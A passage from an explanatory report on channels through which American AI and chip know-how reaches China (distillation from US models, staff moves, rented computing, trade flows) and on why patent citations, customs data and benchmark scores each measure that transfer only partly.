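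AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes another Reuters review, which covered more than 80 papers and patents linked to the Chinese military. To build a model that could run on closed networks, researchers in a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. Researchers at the North University of China used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for monitoring social media, even though Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China.

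But distillation does not always involve foreign knowledge, because a developer can also use it to shrink its own model. In the military review, researchers at the National University of Defence Technology used it to fit an image-processing model onto drones, and AsiaOne names no American teacher model in that case. Counting every Chinese paper on distillation would therefore overstate how much knowledge came from American models.

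The published cases also don't show how common the practice is, because Reuters found them by searching for documents about distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems, so a company that breaks those terms has a reason not to write about it. Academic projects are probably easier to find than the largest commercial ones.

An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Chinese start-up Moonshot denied the Trump administration's accusation that it had used distillation to build its Kimi K3 model. The documented cases show that Chinese developers train on American output, but not how much of China's progress came from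 it. Distillation also doesn't reproduce all of the original model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

Researchers could measure some of this by searching the text of Chinese papers and patents for the names of American models. They would have to separate papers that use GPT-4o's output to train another model from those that only compare their results with GPT-4o's. The search would still find borrowing that patent citations leave out.

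### People and rented computers

Engineers who change jobs take their knowledge of failed experiments and working methods with them. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* mentions a 2024 New York Times report that most of Tesla's early Chinese employees now work for competing Chinese companies. An engineer whom Tesla trained in Shanghai could bring American know-how to a rival without leaving the city, so the transfer would not appear even in migration records.

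That example comes from electric cars, and it would be conjecture to assume that AI know-how has spread to China on the same scale. The evidence on AI scientists who moved between the countries covers their later joint papers but not the methods they brought with them. CVs can show that a researcher left an American laboratory for a Chinese one, but not what she remembered or whether her new employer used it.

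Remote computing lets engineers gain experience with American chips that never enter China. US authorities investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over the supply of American computing power to Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in November 2026, according to Rhodium Group. Neither the investigation nor the listing establishes how much the customers learned from the chips.

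Any of these channels can move in the opposite direction from patent citations. The table gives hypothetical examples for Chinese use of American knowledge.

| Channel | Grows while citations fall | Shrinks while citations rise |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Engineers read more American papers but patent less of their own work | American laboratories publish less, while lawyers cite more old patents |
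| Downloadable models | A company adapts an American model and keeps its changes secret | American developers stop releasing models, so engineers study patents instead |
| Distillation | A company replaces its own patented method with training on American output | American developers block the accounts, while Chinese examiners find more American patents |
| People | Engineers return from America to start-ups that do not patent | Fewer engineers return, while earlier returnees patent work that cites their old employers |
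| Remote computing | A laboratory rents more American chips and publishes nothing about its methods | A laboratory loses access and patents workarounds that cite American chip designs |

### When companies change their filing habits

An export control can also change how much of its work a company patents. The number of patents depends on two things:

patent applications = inventions × share of inventions that the company patents

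Suppose a company makes 100 inventions a year and patents 50 of them. After BIS puts it on the Entity List, it still makes 100 but patents only 38. Its patent applications fall by 24%, the larger of the two declines Cao and colleagues estimated for listed firms. If the inventions it keeps secret are mainly those that draw on American work, citations to American work in its remaining patents will fall as well.

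A sanctioned company might plausibly want more secrecy because its patents could help American officials see what it can make, but the drop in applications does not prove this. Cao and colleagues found better evidence that listed firms file less abroad, though these firms may have done so because they expected fewer foreign sales. China's new requirement to register sales of certain intellectual property to foreign buyers could also discourage companies from moving patents to subsidiaries abroad, but it is too recent for patent data to show whether it has.

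Companies could also file through affiliates. WIPO reports 353 generative AI patent families for Ant Group under its own name, although it is an affiliate of Alibaba. If a listed parent let such an affiliate file its applications, a researcher who matched patents by company name would see the parent's output collapse. Tracking inventors across applicants would help detect this. The idea that companies have moved filings this way because of sanctions is conjecture.

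One company's decisions can substantially affect the totals. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, filed nearly 3,000 generative AI patent families, almost all in 2023, and patent offices published them in 2025. They made up about 8% of generative AI families published that year. WIPO attributes them to SoftBank's broad strategy of investing in AI infrastructure, but someone who sorted the data by filing date could mistake them for a Japanese response to the October 2022 chip rules.

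### What trade records add

Customs data, unlike patents, can show whether chips and machines reached China. In the European Commission Joint Research Centre working paper *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) studied monthly exports of 32 product groups from January 2017 to August 2024. They compared how exports of affected products changed after four rounds of American controls, from June 2020 to November 2023, with how exports changed for products and destinations that the controls did not affect.

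American chip exports to China fell by 21%, about the drop that a 4 to 7% export tax would have caused. American exports of chipmaking equipment did not detectably change. Equipment exports from other countries rose by an average of 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year, with increases of 139% from the European Union and 65% from Japan. Taiwan was the exception, exporting fewer chips and less equipment to China.

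Chinese factories may also have gained know-how from the European and Japanese engineers who installed this equipment, but customs records do not cover that help.

The causal estimate by Bonnet and colleagues adjusts for changes in China's overall trade with each exporter and in each exporter's worldwide sales of a product, but neither adjustment removes the effect of a surge in Chinese demand specifically for chipmaking equipment. China was subsidising new chip factories in these years, which could have raised equipment imports even without American controls. The subsidies could also have hidden a fall in American equipment exports. Buyers may also have stocked up before Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023.

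The product groups in trade data are broad, so they mix controlled chips with ordinary ones. A shipment's value doesn't show how much computing power the chips provide, and a chip in a Malaysian data centre counts as an export to Malaysia even if a Chinese company rents it. Smuggled chips may not appear as exports to China at all.

Trade records also exclude the chips China makes for itself. The market research company TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would have 50% of the country's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. A fall in imports could therefore mean either that laboratories had fewer chips or that they had switched to Chinese ones.

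### Has China solved its supply-chain problems?

TechRadar's September 2026 story *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* cites Morgan Stanley data, reported by the South China Morning Post, on 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the 2026 listings were companies working on technologies for which China depends on foreign suppliers, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were in or close to the chip supply chain.

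These figures show where investors are putting their money, including in companies that have few patents. They do not show that China has solved the problems, because a company can sell shares to fund a new chipmaking machine years before the machine works, if it ever does. The figures also do not establish that export controls caused the change, since Chinese industrial policy favours these companies too.

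### Computing power and the gap between models

Rhodium Group estimates the total computing power available to Chinese companies, wherever the chips are, which neither patents nor customs records show. Rhodium projects that if Washington enforced its controls strictly, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power as China in 2030 if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only 5 times as much if it grew quickly. These projections depend on estimates of smuggling and remote use, which companies have reason to hide. They also cover only what laboratories could run and leave out what their engineers know.

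Model scores reflect all this knowledge, whether a company patented it, kept it secret or took it from a rival. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* uses scores from LMArena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, and finds that downloadable models have been catching up with proprietary ones. Companies in both countries make downloadable models, so this finding does not directly compare China with the United States.

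A Chinese laboratory could match an American one's benchmark score through better algorithms, distillation or rented chips, and the score wouldn't show which. Public scores also leave out models that companies keep for internal use. And a narrowing gap does not prove that export controls failed. If Chinese models went from nine months behind American ones to six, they might have been only three months behind without the controls.
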